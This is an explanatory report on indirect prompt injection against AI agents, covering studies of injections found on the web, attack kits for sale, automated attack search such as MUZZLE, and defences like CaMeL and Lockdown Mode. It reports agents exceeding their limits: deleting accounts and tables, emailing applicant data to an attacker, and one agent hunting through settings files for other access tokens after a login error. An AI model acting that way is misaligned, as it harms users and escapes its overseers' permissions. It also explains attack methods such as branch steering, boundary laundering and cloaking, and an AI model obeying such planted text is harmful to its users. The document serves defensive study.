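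Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could miss injections in images, in disguised wording, in languages other than English and on pages behind a login. It would probably also miss some of the most effective attacks described earlier, which don't use the phrases it looked for. The note that got Hossen's agents to approve an outside app did not contain an instruction to disregard anything, and neither did the login pop-ups in *LoginTrap*. The researchers searched for phrases that openly try to replace the agent's task, so their finding that 99% of the injections do this is weak evidence about hostile pages in general.

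### Trends and severity

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched several editions of the same archive for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, self-promotion, attempts to keep agents away, and malicious injections, which covered data theft and destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

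If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google gives no absolute figures, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. A single site could also account for much of the rise by copying one injection across its pages. One site in Khodayari and colleagues' data contained 1,262 copies of the same template.

The few attempts at data theft that Google found were crude, and one was plainly a site owner's experiment. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Researchers had published effective data-theft methods in 2025, but Google did not find significant numbers of attackers using them.

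Unit 42 looked at pages that appeared in its own monitoring data and rated them by what the author seemed to want.

| Severity | What the author wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | To disrupt the output without lasting harm | Nonsense answers, notices against copying |
| Medium | To bias a judgement | Favourable reviews, a job candidate rated as highly qualified |
| High | To make money or get harmful content approved | Unauthorised payments, promotion of phishing sites |
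| Critical | To damage systems or expose private data | Deleted databases, leaked information, crashed servers |

Unit 42 found that the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The share aimed at destroying data is far higher than in Khodayari and colleagues' count, where attempts to run any command made up about 1%. Unit 42 does not say how many pages it examined, and a security company's monitoring may pick up more suspicious sites than a general archive does.

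The scale also doesn't measure whether an attack could work. Unit 42 says it rates intent because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed. It gave a critical rating to a personal site whose copyright notice contained a request for company information. A critical rating therefore describes the damage that would follow if an agent with the right access followed the instructions, which may be very unlikely.

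The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection was an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injections, hidden in different ways, that told an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The page's author evidently expected some of them to fail and needed only one to succeed. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

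Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Forcepoint published in April 2026, describes ten injections. Two were meant to obtain money, one to delete files, one to obtain a secret key, and one to send the agent to a site's administration page. The other five were meant to block or alter answers, redirect visitors or promote the author.

Even the more alarming pages can have innocent explanations. The page that asked for a secret key also told AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", the hacking-contest term for the hidden text players have to find. Its author may have been trying to stop people from using AI to solve a puzzle.

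Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using injections as a weapon, but names no victim. Sewani also takes the templates shared between sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse but no evidence of coordination, and people copying a well-known joke or notice would leave the same pattern. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both include the site with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, so the companies' cases cannot simply be added together.

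### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell software for writing injections. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported this in August, and *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint, gives the details. Subscriptions advertised on closed forums start at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Sellers also plan to put injections in online advertisements, which would deliver them to agents visiting otherwise honest sites.

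The calendar tool exploits email programs that add an invitation to the calendar before the user accepts it. An assistant that later summarises the day's meetings would read the injection even if the user never opened the message.

Someone who advertises a criminal tool expects to find buyers, but the tool may not work. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would read one of the hidden PDF instructions as intended. It also suggests that criminals have been slow to adopt injections because tricking people still works very well. But a subscription lowers the skill an attacker needs, and the injections that researchers keep finding on web pages may not stay crudely worded.

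### How often models obey what is already on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found worked. They selected 100 injections with different wording, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, the page's underlying code, the full response from the server, and a structured outline of the page as displayed. The researchers checked all 5,200 runs by hand.

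| Models | Runs | Obeyed the injection | Pointed out the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text, compared with 1.1% when given the code or the outline and 0.2% when given the full server response. Small models given plain text obeyed 8% of the time. Plain text removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden from human readers, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

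Some of the low figures reflect failed tests more than models resisting the attack. About a quarter of the runs with the full server response ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. An injection in the response's technical headers would reach the model only if it received the full response, so in some of the other runs the model may never have seen the instruction. In six runs, the model warned about the injected instruction and then followed it.

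The researchers tested models with one task and no tools, rather than whole agents, and recorded only whether the injection changed the summary. The tests cannot show whether a model that switches to German in response to an instruction on a page would also have sent a file or made a payment. A real agent takes many steps, which gives an injection more chances to work, but it may also have safeguards that these models lacked. Khodayari and colleagues say that the true rate for agents could be higher or lower.

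In the study, about eight pages in a million contained an injection, and the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of the 5,200 test runs, or 1.6%. At those rates, an agent that read pages at random and behaved like the average model in the test would follow roughly one injection for every eight million pages it read. Most of those injections would be requests for something like random numbers.

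However, agents find pages through search results and links rather than at random, and an attacker can target both, as whoever made the fake licence page found by Zscaler did. The calculation therefore describes how common injections are on the web, not the danger to an agent that someone wants to attack.

A different injection can produce a very different result on the same kind of task. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, August 2026) describes a laboratory test at Forcepoint on a single email summariser. An injection hidden in the emails' formatting met the team's criteria for success, which were set in advance, every time. The summariser was an easy target because it had no defences, and the injection arrived by email, not from a web page. But the result shows that a low success rate for injections found on the web is partly due to the injections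 themselves.

### Attacks fitted to the agent

A serious attacker can try an injection on a private copy of the agent, see why it fails, and rewrite it. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this process for browser agents in three stages.

The system first monitors the agent during an ordinary task, such as answering posts on a forum, and records which parts of each page the agent focuses on. It then uses the agent's reasoning from that task to write an injection for the most promising place that an ordinary user could edit, and runs the whole task again with the injection in place. If the attack fails, the system analyzes the record and tries different wording or a different place. One successful search, for an attack that deleted the user's account, took about 15 minutes.

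The attacker needs to see the messages between the agent and its model, but only on their own copy of the agent. After that, posting a comment is enough to launch the attack.

The tests used working replicas of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool. In the main test, the BrowserUse agent ran on GPT-4o and faced 11 combinations of task and attack, five times each. The agent began pursuing the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs (78%) but completed it in only 18 (33%). Sometimes it got lost in a long form, and sometimes it returned to the user's task partway through, especially before an irreversible step such as deleting an account.

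A more capable or better organised agent may lose this accidental protection. On the forum, GPT-4.1 deleted the user's account in four of five runs, while GPT-4o did so in one. Agent-E, which has separate components for planning and operating the browser, gave an outsider access to the user's code in four of five runs, compared with two for BrowserUse. Its planning component is told only whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the browser component is following an attacker's instructions.

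In another test, a reply on the classified-ads site sent the agent to the separate database tool, where it deleted a table of orders in two of five runs. The user's task was unrelated to the database.

Syros and colleagues then compared their attacks with the fixed wording of WASP, an earlier benchmark, in ten runs on each of three sites.

| Site | Fixed wording | *MUZZLE* |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 10% | 90% |
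| Forum | 0% | 90% |
| Classified ads | 50% | 80% |
| All three | 20% | 86.7% |

The 86.7% figure measures how reliably a successful injection works again on the same agent. The researchers chose goals for which they had already found a working attack, so an attacker who picks any goal can't expect the same success rate. The models are also old, and newer ones may resist better. The comparison between the columns should stay valid longer than the rates themselves, because an attacker can run the same kind of search against a newer model.

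An injection's success depended on its position as well as its wording. Comments and replies worked best. New forum posts mostly failed because other posts soon pushed them down the page, where the agent never saw them. Some injections on the real web must fail in the same way, which is another reason a count of poisoned pages is a poor measure of how many agents read them.

### What a zero means

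Developers sometimes report that no attack in a test succeeded. This does not establish that the success rate is zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is good once *n* reaches a few dozen. For 720 attempts without a success, the limit is about 0.4%.

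| Test with no successes | Attempts | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| *MUZZLE*'s attempts to make BrowserUse install a webhook | 5 | 45% |
| WASP's fixed wording on the forum | 10 | 26% |
| Each of the six most resistant models in Rall and colleagues' study | 1,068 | 0.3% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Rall and colleagues, for example, tried each of their templates in 12 versions. If a model has learned to recognise a template, it will probably refuse most of its versions, so the test provides less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would, and the true limit is higher than the formula gives.

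More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. On the forum, the fixed wording failed ten times out of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. *MUZZLE*'s wording then succeeded nine times out of ten on the same site. Running the fixed wording another thousand times would have lowered the limit, but it would not have shown how often *MUZZLE*'s wording works.

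No injection succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in the Claude Code benchmark that Anthropic commissioned, but this result has the same limitation. In August 2026, an attack that Rehberger designed for Claude Code succeeded in most of a small number of runs. A success rate of zero is therefore most useful for comparing products that faced the same attacks. It is also more informative when the attackers could see their failures, had time to adapt, and had a reason to keep trying.

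### How small rates add up

Even a correctly measured low rate can be too high for an agent that reads a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
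| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The second row shows the limit for a test in which all 720 attempts failed. Even with that result, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts could be almost certain to succeed.

Whether the attempts are independent depends on what produces the 1% success rate. A model might have a 1% chance of obeying any injection each time it reads one. An attacker who posted the same text 100 times would then have a 63% chance of at least one success. Or the model might always obey 1% of injections and never obey the others. Repeating one of the others would achieve nothing, but 100 different injections picked at random would again give a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and a defender who blocks an account after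 a few suspicious attempts can prevent the rest.

The number of users also matters. If 10,000 agents read one poisoned page and 1% obey on average, the expected number hijacked is 100, whether or not their responses are independent. A company protecting one important account and a criminal who will take money from anyone can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same 1%.

### Does little observed harm mean little risk?

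There are reasonable grounds to think that poisoned pages rarely cause serious harm. Greshake and colleagues described these attacks in 2023, and more than a billion people now use AI products. If the attacks often succeeded, some victims should have noticed missing money or deleted files. Most injections seem to be experiments, jokes or attempts to protect content. The companies that report the attacks name hardly any victims, though most of them sell protection against such attacks and have no obvious reason to play them down. Proofpoint's explanation, that criminals do well enough by deceiving people, fits the evidence.

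Researchers may not see the worst pages. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site can cloak an injection by showing it only to AI agents and giving ordinary crawlers a harmless page. Tenable did this when it tested ChatGPT's search crawler. However, Chen, Chen and Karray rarely found text written only for agents on popular sites, which makes widespread cloaking there less likely. Their result is weaker evidence about obscure sites, where Khodayari and colleagues found injections more common, and about pages that show an injection only to one company's agent.

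Another reply is that victims may not know they were attacked, though this depends on the type of harm. Deleted files and large payments are hard to miss, and cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so the lack of confirmed cases is real evidence that such losses have been rare. It is very weak evidence that altered answers and purchases have been rare. In Wang, Li and colleagues' shop, the most successful attacks left the user with a product of the kind they had asked for, so the user would have nothing to report. Promotion made up only about a tenth of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, but it was more than a hundred times as common as data theft.

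A company that discovers a hijacking may keep it private or be unable to trace the cause. More than six months after the unauthorised release of Cline, no one had established whether the intruder had started with the bug-sorting agent.

The lack of harm so far could also mean that attackers have not tried hard. Researchers who do try often succeed. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes an attack through llms.txt, a file that offers guidance to AI systems. Those agents belonged to large companies, so the weakness also exists outside laboratory replicas.

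Google expects attackers to try harder soon. It thinks they weigh the effort of an attack against the likely gain, and until recently a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. More capable agents are worth more to attackers, who can also use their own agents to prepare attacks with less effort. Growing use alone would also increase hijackings. If agents read ten times as many pages and the other rates stayed the same, there would be ten times as many hijackings.

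The small number of observed losses is evidence only that conspicuous theft and destruction through poisoned web pages have been uncommon so far. It is a poor basis for predicting how risky it will be to let an agent read strangers' pages while logged in to a bank, because the agents, their permissions and the attackers' tools are all changing within months.

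## What limiting permissions prevents, and what it costs

Defenders can make an agent less likely to obey an injection by training the model or filtering what it reads, but attackers who study the defended agent can raise their success rate again. Defenders can also remove permissions, so that the agent cannot do a particular harm however often it obeys injections.

### Making obedience rarer

Google protects Gemini in its Workspace apps, such as Gmail and Docs, with training and filters. According to Gavish, the company collects attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers and public reports. It reproduces each attack and generates variants of it, then uses some variants to retrain its filters and Gemini itself and keeps others for testing. Gavish says this has reduced the attack success rate without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures.

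Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two automatic checks on Claude Code in auto mode. One scans web pages, files and other tool results, and adds a warning to the agent's context if something looks like an injection. The other is the classifier that reviews actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web page or the agent's explanations, so injected text on the page cannot influence it directly.

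The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no pass, which flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass rechecks the flagged actions and reduces that figure to 0.4%, but it also releases some dangerous ones. In Anthropic's early tests, the whole system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real actions, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked a later version, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

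The benchmark in which all 720 attacks failed against Claude in auto mode is weaker evidence for these checks than it seems, because almost none of the attacks worked without them. Without auto mode, the same attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in only 0.09% of attempts on average. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. The benefit was clearer in OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

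### Limits that hold when the agent obeys

The defences in the table work outside the model. The entries show whether each one prevents an outcome once an injection has succeeded.

| Defence | Data theft | Code execution | Misuse of accounts | False answers to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Protects data outside it | No, but limits what the code can reach | Protects accounts whose credentials are outside it | No |
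| Restricted network access | Yes, if no permitted site passes data on | No, but can cut the code off from its controller | Only on blocked sites | No |
| Separate credentials | Protects data they don't open | No | Prevents actions they don't allow | No |
| Logged-out browsing | Protects data behind a login | No | Yes, unless the agent obtains a login | No |
| Limits on links and images | Only by those routes | No | No | No |
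| Human approval | If the user refuses | If the user refuses | If the user refuses | No |
| Plan fixed before reading | Partly; more with rules on where data may go | Yes, unless the plan runs untrusted code | Prevents actions outside the plan | No |

A sandbox gives strong protection but takes work to maintain. Anthropic's engineers point out that somebody has to configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Developers who find this tedious may turn the sandbox off.

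Restricting the network also hinders legitimate work, but the restriction can be partial. In Codex, a developer can turn internet access on, limit it to a list of sites, and choose which types of web request the agent may make. An agent that may only fetch pages cannot submit forms, but it can still put a secret in the address of a page it requests, so preventing theft still depends mostly on the list of sites.

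*Separate credentials* give the agent its own account, with fewer rights than its user has. For example, an agent that prepares expense claims could have an account that can submit claims but not approve them. This works only if the agent can't find credentials with more rights. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens, without any attacker telling it to. Resources such as caches also have to be separate. Cline's bug-sorting agent had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with a job that did.

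Logged-out browsing goes further by giving the agent a browser that is not signed in to any accounts. This would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, which relied on the user's logins. The agent could still have summarised the Reddit page, which was all the user had asked for. However, a logged-out agent can't answer mail or order from the user's shopping account. Users can avoid much of this limitation by keeping a logged-out agent for research and a logged-in one for errands on a few chosen sites, as long as the two share no memory. The protection ends if the user pastes private data into the request or gives the agent a password.

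Limits on links and images reduce an agent's usefulness less, because most answers don't need an image from an unknown server. Even so, vendors have preferred checks to bans. When OpenAI first addressed the image leak, it kept outside images and had ChatGPT check with a server whether each one was safe to display, which Willison (2023) called "a bit weird". Its current system looks for information from the conversation in outgoing requests. OpenAI says that when the system finds any, it either shows the user what the request would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The system protects only the products that use it, and Embrace The Red warns that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know about it.

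### Human approval and automatic checks

Asking the user before each risky action could in principle stop theft, malicious code and misuse of accounts, but people stop reading the requests. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, about 17% refused a dangerous command when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked the same share of commands however long the session had lasted.

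Many users have gone further and switched the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Plans may contain more to object to, since most single actions are harmless. But the gap suggests that an agent should ask for approval of a whole plan once instead of dozens of separate actions.

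Anthropic argues that automatic checks can replace most of these requests. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic's engineers describe auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advise against using it to replace such review on high-stakes systems.

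Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant permission requests, but he objects, in a post on Anthropic's announcement, that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions say to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks like a normal part of the work, but if the program that fetches the files is malicious, it can steal the developer's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

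Anthropic and Willison disagree partly because they compare auto mode with different alternatives. Anthropic compares it with a typical user who clicks through permission requests, and the evidence favours auto mode in that comparison. Willison compares it with an agent that has no access to anything worth stealing. After Rehberger's attack on auto mode in August 2026, Willison (2026) agreed that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract a deliberate attack.

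### CaMeL

Some designs avoid having to judge each action by fixing the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools, so an injection can mislead it but cannot make it send or delete anything.

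An attacker can still misdirect a correct plan by changing the data it uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a meeting reminder.

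1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under a name, so that the privileged model never sees the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. The program specifies that the result must be an email address, so it can't be a paragraph of instructions.
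4. The interpreter tags the address with its source. The address came from an email that a stranger could have written, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user has marked the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They record where each value came from and who may read it. Let *R(v)* be the set of people allowed to read a value *v*. A policy against data theft can then allow a message to recipient *r* only if:

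*r* ∈ *R(v)* for every value *v* used in the message

If the message contains a private document, an injected address would fail this test because the attacker isn't one of the document's permitted readers. The injection also couldn't make the agent delete files, because the program contains no such step. CaMeL therefore prevents unplanned actions in the user's accounts and, with suitable policies, data theft. It prevents code execution only if the program doesn't download and run something untrusted as part of the task.

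CaMeL checks each action as the program reaches it, so a forbidden step may stop a task halfway through. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, added a check of the whole program before it starts. Their system translates the program into a diagram of every path it could take and tests each path against the policies. If it finds a violation, it describes the offending path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program. One of their policies forbids sending money on any path where the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data:

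always (send money ⇒ recipient and amount both untainted)

The same rule would stop an agent from paying a genuine bill after reading the amount in an email. The user would have to approve the payment or loosen the policy. Debenedetti and colleagues write that prompt injections "are not fully solved", because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve too many exceptions will tire of reading them.

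### What CaMeL achieves and what it loses

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper by the developers of a competing system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks. It reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the developers' own system. The developers had an interest in the result, and they had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, which may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks.

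Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how much CaMeL reduces task success on newer models, using systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. They turned off CaMeL's policies, so their results show only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. More capable models seem better at planning for what they cannot see.

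Most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can take another step when a result is unexpected, but CaMeL can follow only the steps already written into its program. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions.

To measure security, the team built a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and ran 949 attacks against each model. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark cannot show whether CaMeL makes that model more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and does not show that GPT-5.5 could resist stronger ones.

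All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injection. The coordinating agent never acted on it, but pasted the summary into its request to a third agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it messaged the colleague and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

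The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They prove that any such system has the weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data and its agents can use one tool's result in a request to another. They remedy this by sending instructions and data separately, so the privileged model in the receiving agent sees only the instructions. With this change, no attack succeeded, and the success rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

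CaMeL can also leak information when it blocks a request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes an agent whose quarantined model reads private notes. If the interpreter blocks a message based on those notes but an attacker can still see its contents, the attacker learns something about the notes. Seeing only which tool the agent tried to use reveals nothing about them. Designers therefore have to block such requests and hide their contents.

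Agents that work by clicking are harder to protect. CaMeL's policies rely on each tool having a fixed function, such as sending an email, but a click can open a menu, buy a product or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. The average plan grew from 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo to 213 lines and 40 branches. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

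It also remained vulnerable to what the researchers call branch steering, in which an attacker controls where a step in the agent's plan leads without adding any steps. For example, plans often include a step to dismiss a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the quarantined model then identifies it as a real one. The agent follows its plan, clicks the fake notice, and arrives at the attacker's site.

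### Compile-and-execute

Piet and colleagues' 2026 proposal addresses this weakness by replacing clicks with named operations. They recommend that web agents "compile and execute" by default, which means writing a complete program for the task before looking at any page, then running it unchanged.

The program needs a list of functions for each website, such as one that returns a product's reviews and one that adds a product to the cart. The list must describe what information each function takes, what it returns and what it changes. Website owners could supply these functions, or developers could build them by automating the site's existing pages. A language model called the compiler sees only the user's request and the function descriptions. It writes the program and tests it on made-up data. An interpreter then runs the program and does not execute any code that appears during the run.

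If a step requires reading ordinary prose, the program can call a quarantined model that has no tools, much as CaMeL does. The interpreter rejects any result that isn't in the required form. A review can therefore influence a value that the program uses, but it can't add a purchase to a program written only to summarise reviews.

Piet and colleagues went through the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark set on copies of shops, forums and other sites, to see how many would fit this design. They judged that 699 (81%) needed no language model after the program had been written. The other 161 (19%) needed a quarantined model to interpret text, but no task required a new plan partway through.

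These are the researchers' judgements, not test results, because they didn't build or run an agent. They also assumed that every site had a complete set of functions, though few sites do. The forum in WebArena offers 16 functions to outside programs, enough for only 33% of its 129 tasks. If a developer has a language model write the missing functions by studying the live site, an injection in a customer's review could put malicious code into a function that every later task uses.

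WebArena may also overstate how well the design works, because its tasks mostly state in full what the user wants. Piet and colleagues give "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them" as a request that compile-and-execute cannot handle safely, since the emails determine the plan. Taking instructions from the inbox makes such an agent useful but also vulnerable, and Straiker's attack on Comet exploited almost exactly this kind of request.

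Fixed programs can also fail because of small mistakes. If the user asks for "furnture", the program may search for that word, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would correct the spelling. Letting an ordinary agent take over after each failure would bring back the original danger, because an attacker could cause the failure. The researchers suggest stopping with an error, writing a new program from the error code alone, or continuing with reduced permissions after the user agrees. However, a fixed program needs fewer calls to a language model, and the agent can reuse it for the same task.

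An attacker can still do damage inside a fixed program if the result of a reading step decides what happens next. One WebArena task is to delete negative reviews, and an injection could make the quarantined model classify a favourable review as negative. Another is to copy the "best" code project of a certain type, and an injection could determine which one the model picks. Copying the project doesn't run its code, but if the program then installed it, the attacker's code would run as a planned step.

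All these designs give up some of what makes agents attractive. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, describes designs that deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for security (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### What vendors ship

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is the clearest example of a product that removes permissions. It turns off or limits many of the features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it is for people who face a higher risk of attack, such as executives and security teams, and most users don't need it.

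In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network. This should also stop leaks that depend on which of several permitted pages the agent opens, because the attacker can't see it open any of them. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the other restrictions. ChatGPT loses its agent mode and deep research feature, can't download files for analysis, and may not show images in ordinary answers. Shopping agents and the feature that connects to users' finances also stop working.

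These restrictions remove most of the outbound channels, and without agent mode, ChatGPT is much less able to misuse accounts. However, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off connected apps in company-managed workspaces, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything an attacker could see. The mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged, so a memory planted earlier could still affect its answers. It does not restrict network access in Codex, and users with personal accounts can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

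OpenAI uses an "Elevated Risk" label for features that stay on, such as the setting that gives Codex internet access. The label explains the danger but does not remove any permissions.

Google protects Workspace with some fixed rules as well as training and filters. Gavish lists user confirmation, sanitization of web addresses, and policies on chaining tools. He does not spell out the policies, but one could, for example, stop an agent from sending mail after it has read a stranger's document. Google controls the rules centrally and can change them faster than it can retrain a model, so it can block a newly discovered attack while it works on a broader defence.

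The companies differ in how close they say they are to a solution. Google does not expect a final solution. OpenAI calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem" and says that Lockdown Mode cannot guarantee that no data will leak. Anthropic conceded in its announcement of auto mode that some risk remains, but according to Willison, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Rehberger's attack followed within three weeks.

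### The answer remains exposed

None of these defences stops a poisoned page from changing what the agent tells its user, because the agent's purpose is to answer and the defences must allow that. OpenAI warns on its help page that even in Lockdown Mode, an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could make an answer wrong.

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help here either. A program that fetches a clinic's reviews, has a quarantined model summarise them and shows the user the result runs correctly even if one review contains an instruction to leave out the complaints. Restricting the form of the result helps a little. If the program accepts only a star rating, an injection can change the rating but can't add a link or a false warning. A summary has to be free text, so the program can't restrict it this way.

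The exception is a task that doesn't require a model to read anything. If a shop stores prices and ratings as numbers, a fixed program can find the highest-rated headphones under $200 by sorting them, and an instruction hidden in a review has no effect because no model reads it. Fake ratings would still distort the result, as they would for a person. Piet and colleagues judged that 80% of WebArena's shopping tasks could work this way, but only 2 of the 23 tasks on its copy of Wikipedia, where the answers are mostly in prose.
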